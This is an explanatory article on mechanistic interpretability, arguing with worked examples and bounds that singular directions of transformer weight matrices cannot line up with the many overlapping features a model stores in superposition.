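# Why the singular directions of weight matrices miss features held in superposition

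## What are singular directions, features and superposition?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. In a large language model, most of those numbers are weights, which are stored in large matrices and stay the same whatever text comes in. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a list of simple parts. Each part has one direction that it responds to and one that it produces, called singular directions. Researchers can compute these directions from the matrix alone, without running the model on any text. Some researchers interpret them as the features that the model uses, which are the separate properties of the input that it represents, such as "this is in French".

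A weight matrix may have far too few singular directions for each feature to have its own. It has at most as many on each side as that side has dimensions, and those on the same side are at right angles to one another. Language models appear to represent many more features than that, along directions that overlap. This is called superposition.

### The matrices that read and write

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token from its first layer to its last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own result back through another. So at any depth the stream is just the sum of the token's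 starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. (Each layer also rescales the stream before reading it. Most analyses of the weights fold that step into the matrices or ignore it.)

GPT-2 medium, an old OpenAI model still used as a test case, has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. One of the two parts of each layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Its input matrix turns the stream's 1,024 numbers into 4,096 neuron values, the usual four per dimension. A nonlinear function then acts on each value separately, and the output matrix turns the results back into 1,024 numbers.

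The other part consists of attention heads, 16 per layer in this model, which move information from one token to another. Each head contains four small matrices that act only in pairs, so one can multiply each pair into a single matrix. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, takes the streams of two tokens and gives a score that sets how much the later token attends to the earlier one. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, sets what the head copies from the attended token and what it writes to the attending token's stream. Both matrices are 1,024 by 1,024, but everything inside a head passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so their rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can pass on, is at most 64.

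| Matrix | What it does | Size in GPT-2 medium | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input | reads the stream into the neurons | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,024 |
| MLP output | writes the neurons' values to the stream | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 |
| QK, per head | scores a pair of tokens for attention | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 |
| OV, per head | copies from one token, writes to another | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 |

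The 1,024 coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 paper that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Looking at coordinate 517 on its own is therefore mostly pointless. Anyone who wants to read the stream has to get meaningful directions from somewhere else, and the weights are an obvious place to look.

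### The singular value decomposition

Any matrix W is equal to a sum of this form:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here each vₖ is an input direction and each uₖ an output direction, all of length 1. The singular values sₖ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest, and r is the rank. For an input x, the kth term contributes sₖ(vₖ·x)uₖ to the output. The dot product vₖ·x measures how much of vₖ the input contains, and the term scales that amount by sₖ and writes the result along uₖ.

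The number of pairs equals the matrix's rank. The input directions are all orthogonal (at right angles) to one another, and so are the output directions. But uₖ need not be orthogonal to its own vₖ, and for an MLP matrix the two are in different spaces, one in the residual stream and the other in the space of neurons.

A small case makes this concrete. Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It has rank 2, so the decomposition has two terms:

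| | Input direction v | Singular value s | Output direction u | The term as a matrix (rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 6.71 | (0.32, 0.95) | (1.5, 1.5), (4.5, 4.5) |
| k = 2 | (0.71, −0.71) | 2.24 | (0.95, −0.32) | (1.5, −1.5), (−0.5, 0.5) |

The vector (1, 0) has a component of 0.71 along each input direction. The first term maps it to (1.5, 4.5) and the second to (1.5, −0.5). These add up to (3, 4), which is the matrix's output for (1, 0). The same steps give (0, 5) for the input (0, 1). The two outputs point in fairly similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8, while u₁ and u₂ are at a right angle. Deleting the second term leaves a matrix of rank 1, which sends the input (1, −1) to zero and whose outputs all lie along u₁.

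Flipping the signs of uₖ and vₖ together leaves their term unchanged, so the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. In a QK matrix, uₖ reads the token that attends and vₖ reads the token it attends to. Neither writes to the residual stream, because the result is an attention score.

Singular directions look like a good way to read a network for three reasons. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an explanatory post on interpretability, compares each pair of them to a neuron in an MLP, which also has a direction it reads and a direction it writes. Keeping only the largest terms of the sum gives the best approximation to the matrix possible with that many terms, so "most important first" has a precise meaning. Singular directions also rotate with the stream, so they don't depend on its meaningless coordinates. But the post notes two ways in which neurons differ. They have a nonlinear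 function between reading and writing, and they outnumber the dimensions of the stream by four to one, so some of their directions have to overlap, which singular directions never do.

### Features as directions

"Feature" is harder to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses some possible definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein structure may well use chemistry that nobody has described yet. Elhage and colleagues settle, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

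How a model represents a feature is a separate matter, and here the working assumption is simple: a feature is a direction in activation space, the space of the vectors that a layer produces. If feature i has direction fᵢ (of length 1) and is present with strength aᵢ, the activation is

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

In a classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. The strengths aᵢ can depend on the text in any way, however complicated, but the vector must be a linear function of the strengths.

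Some features do not seem to fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way. A circle needs two dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also appear to use these circles when they do arithmetic with days and months, so the circles are probably not just an artifact of how the data was plotted. Each circle still lies in a small subspace, and the argument about singular directions is much the same with small subspaces in place of lines. From here on, "feature" means a single direction unless stated otherwise.

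### Superposition and what it costs

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles. If a model represents more features than that, at least some of them must overlap. Suppose one tries to read feature i by projecting h onto fᵢ. The result is

fᵢ·h = aᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of aⱼ times fᵢ·fⱼ)

The first term is the true strength. The rest is interference, a false signal that comes from other features because their directions are not quite orthogonal to fᵢ.

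The superposition hypothesis is that a network might accept this drawback in order to fit in more features. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the standard statement of it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers had speculated about the hypothesis and that mathematicians and neuroscientists have long studied similar ideas. They demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to compress five made-up features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all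 five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon's geometry shows why it matters how often features are present. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the remaining two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset before it removes the 0.31s but slightly shrinks the true reading. If two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. No fixed offset can correct this, because the absent feature's reading is higher than those of the active ones. If features are rare, though, two are seldom active together.

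*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates the trade-off for an even smaller case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p, independently of the other. Storing only the first feature and always guessing "off" for the second gives an expected squared error of p. Alternatively, the two features can share the dimension, with the first stored as +1 and the second as −1. A ReLU on each side then reads both correctly unless they are on together, when they cancel out, so the expected error is 2p². For features that are on 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Sharing gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one half, at least compared with always guessing "off", which is rather crude.

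The gain in this example depends on the nonlinear step. The best linear readout of either feature recovers only half of its variance, however rare the features become. Projecting onto a singular direction is a linear readout, so this limit applies to it.

Interference can be weaker in higher dimensions than in two. The number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and in 1,024 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. There is also reason to expect crowding in the residual stream, because the 24 MLPs of GPT-2 medium have 98,304 neurons in total, which all write to the same 1,024 dimensions. None of this proves that language models use superposition, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. But these facts make the hypothesis natural, and most current work on finding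 features assumes it.

### A rotated code is not superposition

Researchers first suspected superposition because they saw that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, so the two are different phenomena.

Shi and colleagues show this with two neurons and two features. At first, each feature has its own neuron, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features look mixed only along the neuron axes. Their directions are still at right angles, so projecting onto one picks up nothing of the other, and rotating back restores the original code with no loss.

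If five feature directions lie in the same plane, however, no rotation makes them orthogonal, because rotation preserves the angles between them. Following earlier work, the survey therefore defines superposition by the feature directions, not the neurons. Each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover all of them to within a stated tolerance. The second condition rules out codes that are merely lossy. Three directions at 120° in a plane satisfy this condition if the features are rare, since a ReLU then recovers any single active feature exactly. They fail it if all three tend to be active together at equal strength, because the vectors then sum to zero and the decoder can't distinguish the result from an empty input.

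The two cases call for different tools for reading weights. Reading a rotated code requires the right set of orthogonal axes, and the singular value decomposition provides a set of orthogonal axes, though not necessarily the right one. When features are in superposition, no set of orthogonal axes matches them all.

Researchers still interpret singular directions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, splits MLP matrices into orthogonal rank-1 parts, describes them as interpretable, and offers this as an alternative to training a second network to find the features. *Beyond Components*, from 2025, splits heads and MLPs in the same way and claims to reveal "superposed and independent computations" inside a single one. That is a bold claim, because singular directions are orthogonal and can't outnumber the matrix's rank, and it is unclear whether they can reveal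 features that overlap and outnumber it. For example, an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has at most 64 singular directions on each side, so at most 64 features can line up exactly with its input directions, however many pass through the head.

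## How many features can singular directions line up with?

Nobody expects a trained model's features to line up perfectly with singular directions, so a fairer test also counts near misses. The alignment between a feature and a singular direction is the absolute value of the cosine between them, which is 1 if they coincide up to sign and 0 if they are at right angles. The number of features that can have a high alignment with some singular direction of a matrix depends only on the matrix's rank and on how much the features overlap, so we can calculate the limit without examining any model.

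### The limit from rank and right angles

A matrix of rank r has r orthogonal singular directions on each side. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of a feature's alignments with the directions on one side add up to at most 1. Two of these alignments therefore can't both be above 0.71 (the square root of one half), so a feature can closely match at most one direction on each side.

Now suppose that two features are both close to the same singular direction. If each is within an angle θ of it, ignoring signs, they are within 2θ of each other. In terms of cosines, if both features have an alignment of at least c with a singular direction v, then the absolute cosine between them is at least 2c² − 1. To see this, write the two features as

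f = av + p and g = bv + q

where p and q are the parts at right angles to v. Then f·g = ab + p·q. The first term has a size of at least c². Each of p and q has a squared length of at most 1 − c², so p·q can cancel at most 1 − c² of the first term, which leaves 2c² − 1. This is positive only if c is above 0.71, and below that the argument gives no limit.

The coherence of a set of features, m, is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. By the last result, two features that both had an alignment above √((1 + m)/2) with the same singular direction would have an absolute cosine above m, which contradicts the definition of m. So at most one feature per singular direction can exceed this threshold, and at most r features can exceed it on each side of the matrix, however many features there are.

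Two features that point in exactly opposite directions are an exception, because they lie on the same line and one singular direction can match both. If the set contains such pairs, and m is the largest overlap between features that are not opposite each other, the limit becomes 2r. The toy network that stored four features in two dimensions, as two opposite pairs, reaches this limit because two orthogonal directions match all four features perfectly.

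Because singular directions are orthogonal, features that match different ones face a further constraint. If f is within θ of one singular direction and g is within θ of another, the angle between f and g is at least 90° − 2θ, so their absolute cosine is at most 2c√(1 − c²), where c = cos θ is the alignment. This bound is zero for perfect matches, 0.28 for alignments of 0.99 and 0.59 for alignments of 0.95. For alignments of 0.78 it is so close to 1 that it rules out almost nothing. The features therefore have to be nearly orthogonal to each other only if they match their singular directions very closely. But two features with a cosine of 0.5 can't both have an alignment above 0.97, whichever singular directions they are near.

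A pentagon of five features in two dimensions illustrates these limits. Ignoring signs, the five lines are 36° apart, so the coherence is 0.81 and the threshold is 0.95. A matrix that acts on this plane has two input singular directions, so at most two of the five features can exceed 0.95. In the best case, each singular direction is 9° from a feature, an alignment of 0.99. These two features have a cosine of 0.31 with each other, the most that orthogonality allows at that alignment. The other three features have alignments of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.71.

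Those three may look acceptable because, in two dimensions, every feature has an alignment of at least 0.71 with one of any two orthogonal directions. In 768 dimensions, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.036.

### How many features fit in the space

This limit matters because a model may have room for far more features than dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, any n points can be mapped into a space of roughly (log n)/ε² dimensions while changing every squared distance by a factor of at most 1 ± ε. Applied to n unit vectors at right angles to one another, plus the origin, the lemma gives n directions whose cosines with one another are at most about 2ε. For a fixed ε, the number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Larsen and Nelson proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that no general method of mapping points can reduce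 the required number of dimensions by more than a constant factor.

The lemma leaves out the constants, which matter at the size of real models, so a direct calculation with random directions is more informative. In d dimensions, the chance that two random directions have an absolute cosine above ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that about e^(dε²/4) directions can fit with no pair above ε. This estimate grows exponentially with d, but in 768 dimensions it is useful only if the allowed overlap is not tiny. It gives about 32 million directions if the largest overlap is 0.3, and about 2,200 if it is 0.2. At 0.1 it gives only about seven, although 768 directions fit with no overlap at all.

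The Welch bound gives the smallest coherence that n directions can have in d dimensions. The n × n matrix of their cosines has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal, so the squares of its entries sum to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n to that sum, and the other n(n − 1) entries contribute the rest. The average squared cosine between two different directions is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest absolute cosine is at least the square root of that. A set of directions can reach this bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine.

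### An example with 24,576 features

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Suppose that it represents 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension, and that their directions are random. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured from the model.

| Quantity | Value (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible coherence, from the Welch bound | 0.036 |
| Largest overlap to expect among the random directions | about 0.21 |
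| Alignment that only one feature per singular direction can exceed | 0.78 |
| Most features above 0.78, for a matrix of rank 768 | 768 (3.1%) |
| Most features above 0.78, for a head of rank 64 | 64 (0.26%) |
| Best alignment of a typical feature with any of 768 singular directions | about 0.12 |

The largest overlap is much higher than the Welch bound because there are 302 million pairs. A typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.036, but the most extreme among that many pairs is nearly six times as large.

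Orthogonal directions can reach the limit of 768 features. If we pick 768 of the features at random and find the set of orthogonal directions closest to them, each feature has an alignment of about 0.85 with its own direction. A matrix with those singular directions would be a much better guide to the chosen features than to the other 23,808, whose best alignments would typically still be around 0.12. If the singular directions had no special relation to the features, even the best match among all 24,576 features would have an alignment of only about 0.20.

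Lowering the alignment threshold from 0.78 relaxes the limit, but slowly at first. If k features all have an alignment of at least c with the same direction, and no two overlap by more than m, then k is at most (1 − m)/(c² − m), provided that c² > m. In the example, at most two features can share a singular direction at an alignment of 0.7, and at most five can at 0.6, which allows at most 16% of the features to have a match. At 0.5, the limit is around 20 per direction, which excludes little. At that alignment, though, the singular direction contains only a quarter of the feature's squared length, so calling it a match would be generous.

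A more serious weakness is that real features are not random. A model may well put features with similar meanings close together, and a single pair with a cosine of 0.95 would raise the coherence of the whole set to that value and the threshold to 0.99. The limit then barely constrains individual features, but it still applies to groups of them. If several features all have an alignment above 0.9 with one singular direction, every two of them must overlap by more than 0.62. So a singular direction can closely match several features only if they are similar to each other.

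### Spanning a feature is not the same as finding it

None of this means that the decomposition throws information away. The 768 input directions of a full-rank matrix span the entire stream, so any feature f is a combination of them:

f = (v₁·f)v₁ + (v₂·f)v₂ + … + (v₇₆₈·f)v₇₆₈

Anyone who already knows f can use the decomposition to calculate exactly what the matrix does to it.

Any 768 independent directions span a 768-dimensional space, even if they are chosen at random. The singular directions therefore span every feature in that space, but this only means that some combination of them equals each feature. To identify a feature, a method must also find the right coefficients among infinitely many possibilities, and the singular value decomposition doesn't provide them.

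For a typical feature in the example, the best-aligned singular direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the feature's squared length, and roughly the 95 best-aligned directions are needed to account for half (again calculated for random directions). Interpreting singular directions one at a time, as people usually do, would therefore give little hint of such a feature, even though the full set contains it.

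An attention head's singular directions do not span the residual stream. A head of rank 64 reads only a 64-dimensional subspace, which contains on average one twelfth of a random feature's squared length. If the head reads many features weakly in this way, they all share the same 64 directions.

### How the objection arose

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a post claiming that the singular directions of GPT-2's weight matrices are highly interpretable. A commenter pointed out that singular value decomposition returns no more directions than the matrix's rank, so it could never recover a Johnson–Lindenstrauss packing, a set of many nearly orthogonal directions. The commenter suggested sparse coding, which looks for a larger set of directions and represents each activation using only a few of them.

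Another reader, Noa Nabeshima, made the same point with numbers. If a model uses 10,000 directions in a stream of 768 dimensions, the decomposition can return at most 768 of them, or under 8%. Nabeshima added that directions packed so tightly must interfere with one another, so the decomposition is wrong to assume they are orthogonal. Models might also store features as rays, which have a definite sign, rather than as lines. And if the decomposition is viewed as a greedy search that takes the most important direction first, the errors might grow in later directions. Nabeshima offered all of this only as a possible explanation, but did observe that in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the leading principal directions seemed interpretable and later ones quickly became less so.

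Millidge and Black accepted the limit but replied that nobody knew how much of the available capacity networks use, so the singular directions might still include a reasonable fraction of the directions that matter. If a network packs similar features close together, a singular direction might also be a useful average of them. Millidge and Black said they were already working on sparse coding as a parallel project.

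Millidge and Black also argued that their method decomposes the weights, not the activations, and that a single weight matrix need not use all the features packed into the residual stream. This is a fair point about an attention head of rank 64, which may have a narrow function. It seems weaker for an MLP, whose neurons read the stream along overlapping directions. Millidge and Black also conceded that their method couldn't rule out that a network might compute with mixtures of several singular directions. In that case, the singular directions would span a feature without identifying it.

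*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) lists superposition among the things that any way of splitting up a network's weights must allow for, along with computations spread across several neurons, heads or layers. The singular directions of a single matrix fail this requirement whenever the features outnumber the rank. Braun and colleagues instead look for parts that need not be orthogonal, and in a toy model with more features than dimensions, they recovered one part for each feature.

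### Counting over the whole model

There is a good reply to all this. The rank limits the singular directions of one matrix, but a model has hundreds of matrices, and singular directions from different matrices need not be orthogonal. The 384 heads of GPT-2 medium have up to 64 OV input directions each, which gives 24,576 directions in a stream of 1,024 dimensions. (That this equals the number of features in the example above is a coincidence.) The other matrices add more:

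| Matrices | Number in the model | Highest rank of each | Directions that read the stream | Directions that write to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV | 384 | 64 | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| QK | 384 | 64 | 49,152 | none |
| MLP input | 24 | 1,024 | 24,576 | none |
| MLP output | 24 | 1,024 | none | 24,576 |
| All | 816 | – | 98,304 | 49,152 |

These counts are upper limits, obtained by multiplication. Each QK matrix counts twice because both its sides read the residual stream. The total is up to 147,456 directions, or 144 per dimension of the stream, which is more than enough for superposition.

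So the rank argument alone can't show that the singular directions of a whole model are too few to match its features. A model could have many times more features than dimensions, and each feature could still match a singular direction in some matrix, as long as the features each matrix handles are few and nearly orthogonal. This fits with a guess by Nabeshima that several heads sometimes attend in the same pattern because a single head doesn't have room for all the features, so the model has to use other heads to write the rest.

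But having more directions does not by itself make a close match likely. Suppose again that features and singular directions are unrelated. In GPT-2 medium, a typical feature's best alignment with the 1,024 singular directions of one full-rank matrix would be about 0.11. With all 147,456 directions to choose from, it would rise only to about 0.14. Close matches rarely happen by chance in a space with this many dimensions, so the larger count helps only if training has lined the singular directions up with features, which requires separate evidence.

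The count is also a high estimate, because many matrices may use the same feature. If each feature matched singular directions in ten matrices, the directions would cover only a tenth as many features. A researcher still has to find out which of the 147,456 candidates match features and which are mixtures, because the weights contain no labels to distinguish them.

Pooling also doesn't remove the constraint within each matrix. Two features that overlap strongly can't both closely match singular directions of the same head, even if other heads supply thousands more directions, so they would have to be matched in different heads. But related features are the most likely to overlap, and a single head with a specialised job would plausibly handle them together. Similarly, if an MLP uses more features than its rank, its own singular directions can't match them all. Other layers' singular directions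 may happen to match some of those features, but anyone trying to explain that MLP needs to know which features it reads.

It is also unclear which matrices to decompose. If two heads always attend to the same token, their combined effect is the sum of their OV matrices, and one could defend decomposing either the sum or each matrix separately. The sum can have a rank of up to 128, and its singular directions are generally not those of either head.

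### Cutting one matrix into blocks

The same trick can work inside a single matrix. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) cuts a matrix into blocks of columns and decomposes each block separately. Output directions from the same block are orthogonal, but those from different blocks can overlap, so the blocks together can have more output directions than the rank of the whole matrix.

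The test case is Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Its MLP output matrix has 9,216 columns, one for each neuron. The default block size of 512 columns gives 18 blocks with up to 512 directions each, or up to 9,216 output directions in total, four times the matrix's rank. A single block containing every column gives the ordinary singular value decomposition, while blocks of one column give the output directions of individual neurons. Splitting the matrix does not help with the input directions, which remain orthogonal because those from different blocks involve different neurons.

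Manvi and Tajreen ran the model on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and scored each direction by the average share of the layer output's squared length that lay along it, minus the share along a random direction. With the same number of directions for each method, blocks scored higher than the whole matrix almost everywhere. For the MLP output matrix of layer 12, blocks scored 0.122 and the whole matrix scored 0.015. For the attention output matrix of layer 18, the scores were 0.383 and 0.102. In the last layer's MLP, both methods scored 0.013.

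This measure puts orthogonal directions at a disadvantage because their shares of any vector add up to at most 1, so the apparent large improvement may be misleading. The default settings give 36 directions for the MLP matrix, two per block, and 36 orthogonal directions could average at most 0.028. If the reported scores are averages over directions, as the paper's labels suggest, then the blocks' 0.122 is possible only because their directions overlap heavily. Many blocks may be finding the same strong output direction rather than many distinct features.

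Another experiment by Manvi and Tajreen supports the same conclusion. They rebuilt each output from the best eight directions available and varied how many directions each block supplied. In the layer 12 MLP, raising the number from one per block to sixteen barely changed the score, from 0.482 to 0.485. They conclude that the extra directions are mostly redundant. But even sixteen per block gives only 288 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so they did not test a set larger than the rank.

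The choice of blocks is also somewhat arbitrary. Reordering an MLP's neurons, along with their weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but puts different neurons in each block. For matrices that read the stream, the blocks depend on the stream's coordinates, which are arbitrary. Manvi and Tajreen report that their method passed their checks in all 182 combinations of layer and matrix, but they tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. They also say that their score measures energy, not meaning. They don't label the directions or claim to replace methods for finding concepts. A direction that accounts for a large share of every output would score very well, even if its contribution were the same for all text and carried no information about the input.

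## What does a singular direction show when features overlap?

A singular direction that doesn't match any feature still has to point somewhere, and the pentagon of five features in a plane is small enough to work out where. Label the features A to E and make them the columns of a matrix F:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |

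F multiplies each of the five features by its strength and adds the results, much as an MLP output matrix turns neuron values into a vector in the residual stream. F has rank 2, so it has two output singular directions for five features.

### Five equal features

To find the output singular directions, multiply F by its transpose. They are the eigenvectors of the resulting 2 × 2 matrix, FFᵀ, which means the directions that it stretches without turning. The stretching factor is the square of the singular value. Here the squared first coordinates of the five features add up to 2.5, and so do the squared second coordinates. The products of first and second coordinates cancel, because B mirrors E and C mirrors D. So

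FFᵀ = 2.5 × the identity matrix

This matrix stretches every direction equally, so both singular values are 1.58 (the square root of 2.5), and any two perpendicular directions are valid singular directions. A computer will return one pair, but the choice depends on the details of the algorithm and carries no information about the five features.

Mathematicians call such a set of vectors a tight frame. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, define it by the condition that FFᵀ equals some positive number A times the identity. Their example is three vectors at 120° in a plane, for which A is 1.5. A tight frame makes it easy to rebuild any vector x from its projections onto the features, because

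x = (1/A) × (the sum, over every feature i, of (x·fᵢ)fᵢ)

For n features of length 1 in d dimensions, A is n/d, so the singular values give the number of features per dimension if one already knows that every feature has length 1. They don't show how the features are arranged. For example, two features at right angles plus three at 120° to each other also have an FFᵀ of 2.5 times the identity, so they have the same output directions and singular values as the pentagon.

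In this example, one could read the features off the columns of F, but the columns of a trained matrix need not be features. The columns of a head's W_O, for instance, are arbitrary, because one can rotate the 64 numbers inside the head and adjust W_V to match without changing what the head does.

Tight frames also arise in training, at least in toy models. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 small networks to store 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions. They measured each feature's share of a dimension with a formula from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which divides the fourth power of the feature's length by the sum of its squared dot products with all features, itself included. Each of the pentagon's five features gets 0.4 of a dimension, for a total of 2. In the trained networks, the shares added up to nearly the number of dimensions. Ivanov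 and colleagues proved that when the shares add up to exactly that number, each feature lies entirely within one eigenspace of FFᵀ (a set of directions that FFᵀ stretches by the same factor), and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame.

They illustrate this with five made-up features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to the plane. The singular values are 1.41 for the axis and 1.22, twice, for the plane. So the decomposition finds the line that "heads" and "tails" share and the plane of the other three, but it can return any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane. Ivanov and colleagues argue that the shared subspaces are worth knowing because they show which features can interfere. However, they have confirmed only in toy models that the shares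 fill the available dimensions, and even there a few of the rarest features were spread over several eigenspaces.

### Making some features stronger

The features in a real matrix probably differ in strength. In F, a feature's strength is the length of its column, and lengthening a column from 1 to 1.2 is enough to determine the singular directions. The table gives the result for three choices.

| Features of length 1.2 | Singular values | Angle of top direction | Alignment of A, B, C, D, E with it |
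|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.71, 1.58 | 0° | 1, 0.31, 0.81, 0.81, 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.75, 1.67 | 36° | 0.81, 0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 |
| A and C | 1.82, 1.61 | 162° | 0.95, 0, 0.95, 0.59, 0.59 |

When only A is longer than the others, the top direction is exactly A. This is true even if A is only 1% longer, although the singular values are then almost equal, at 1.587 and 1.581. Lengthening B by 1% instead would turn the top direction by 72°.

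No singular direction matches the other four features. The second singular direction must be at right angles to A, so it lies halfway between B and the reverse of E. Its alignment with each is 0.95, but much of that is because there are only two dimensions.

When the neighbours A and B are both longer, the top direction falls midway between them, at a cosine of 0.81 to each, and matches neither. It has an alignment of 1 with D, although D is no stronger than before. This is a coincidence of the pentagon, where the direction midway between two neighbours is exactly opposite a third feature. Anyone who compared the singular direction with a list of the true features would find a perfect match with D and wrongly conclude that the matrix favours it.

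Lengthening A and C gives a top singular direction that matches none of the five features. One end points close to A and the other close to C, because the lines through A and C are only 36° apart. Unequal lengths move the direction towards the stronger feature. With A at length 1.2 and B at length 1.1, the direction is 12° from A and 60° from B.

### What the top direction maximises

These cases follow from one rule. The top output direction is the unit vector whose squared dot products with the columns of F have the largest sum, and each later direction maximises the same sum among the directions at right angles to the earlier ones. If one feature dominates the sum, the top direction will be close to it. If several related features are strong, the sum is largest somewhere between them, so the top direction is a kind of average. If the features fill the space evenly, the sum is about the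 same in every direction and none stands out.

The 24,576 random features in 768 dimensions from the earlier example come close to the even case. If they all have length 1, random matrix theory predicts singular values between about 4.7 and 6.7, compared with 5.7 for every singular value of an exact tight frame. The top direction ranks first because thousands of features happen to align with it slightly more than they would with a random direction. Its typical alignment with a feature is about 0.042, compared with 0.036 for a random direction.

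A full weight matrix has features on both its input and output sides. Suppose it reads feature fᵢ and writes the vector oᵢ in response. If the output vectors are orthogonal, the rule also applies to the input directions, with the length of oᵢ as the strength of feature i. If some output vectors are similar, the averaging becomes stronger. In the extreme case, the matrix writes the same vector for A and B, so it has rank 1 and its only input direction is the exact average of A and B. The average describes this matrix correctly, because the matrix responds only to the sum of A and B and can't distinguish between them.

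Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks with too few dimensions sometimes merge the features themselves, storing two correlated features a and b as a single direction, (a + b)/√2. So when a singular direction looks like an average of two features, the network may not store them separately.

### Clusters of related features

The amount of averaging depends on how features are arranged. If related features were scattered at random, a singular direction would rarely be a recognisable average of them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to store lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. Words that often occur together got directions that reinforce one another, so some of the interference was useful. This produced clusters of words with related meanings, especially in networks trained with weight decay (a penalty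 on large weights).

If a matrix contains ten features of length 1, one for each of ten musical instruments, and the cosine between every two is 0.5, the top singular direction points along their average. It has a singular value of 2.35 and a cosine of 0.74 with each feature. The other nine singular values are all 0.71, so the remaining singular directions are arbitrary within a nine-dimensional space. The singular value decomposition therefore recovers a general "musical instrument" direction but doesn't identify the directions for individual instruments, even though the matrix contains one for each.

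When two features of equal length overlap, the singular directions are their sum and their difference. The two features lie at opposite ends of the difference, which makes it look as though the model represents two similar things as opposites.

### Reading singular directions as lists of words

The best-known evidence that singular directions are meaningful is a 2022 post by Millidge and Black. To choose its next token, GPT-2 scores each of about 50,000 tokens by taking the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a vector stored for that token. Millidge and Black scored the tokens the same way for each singular direction of the weight matrices, using the side of the matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. If most of the list had a common theme, they counted the direction as interpretable.

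Many lists did have a clear theme. In GPT-2 medium, a head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer dealt mostly with places, but also had a direction for computer operating systems. A third head had apparently unrelated themes, including cold, rain, killing and dogs. In some heads, many directions had no clear theme. The approach also worked much less well on QK matrices, perhaps because these deal more with syntax and position than with meaning.

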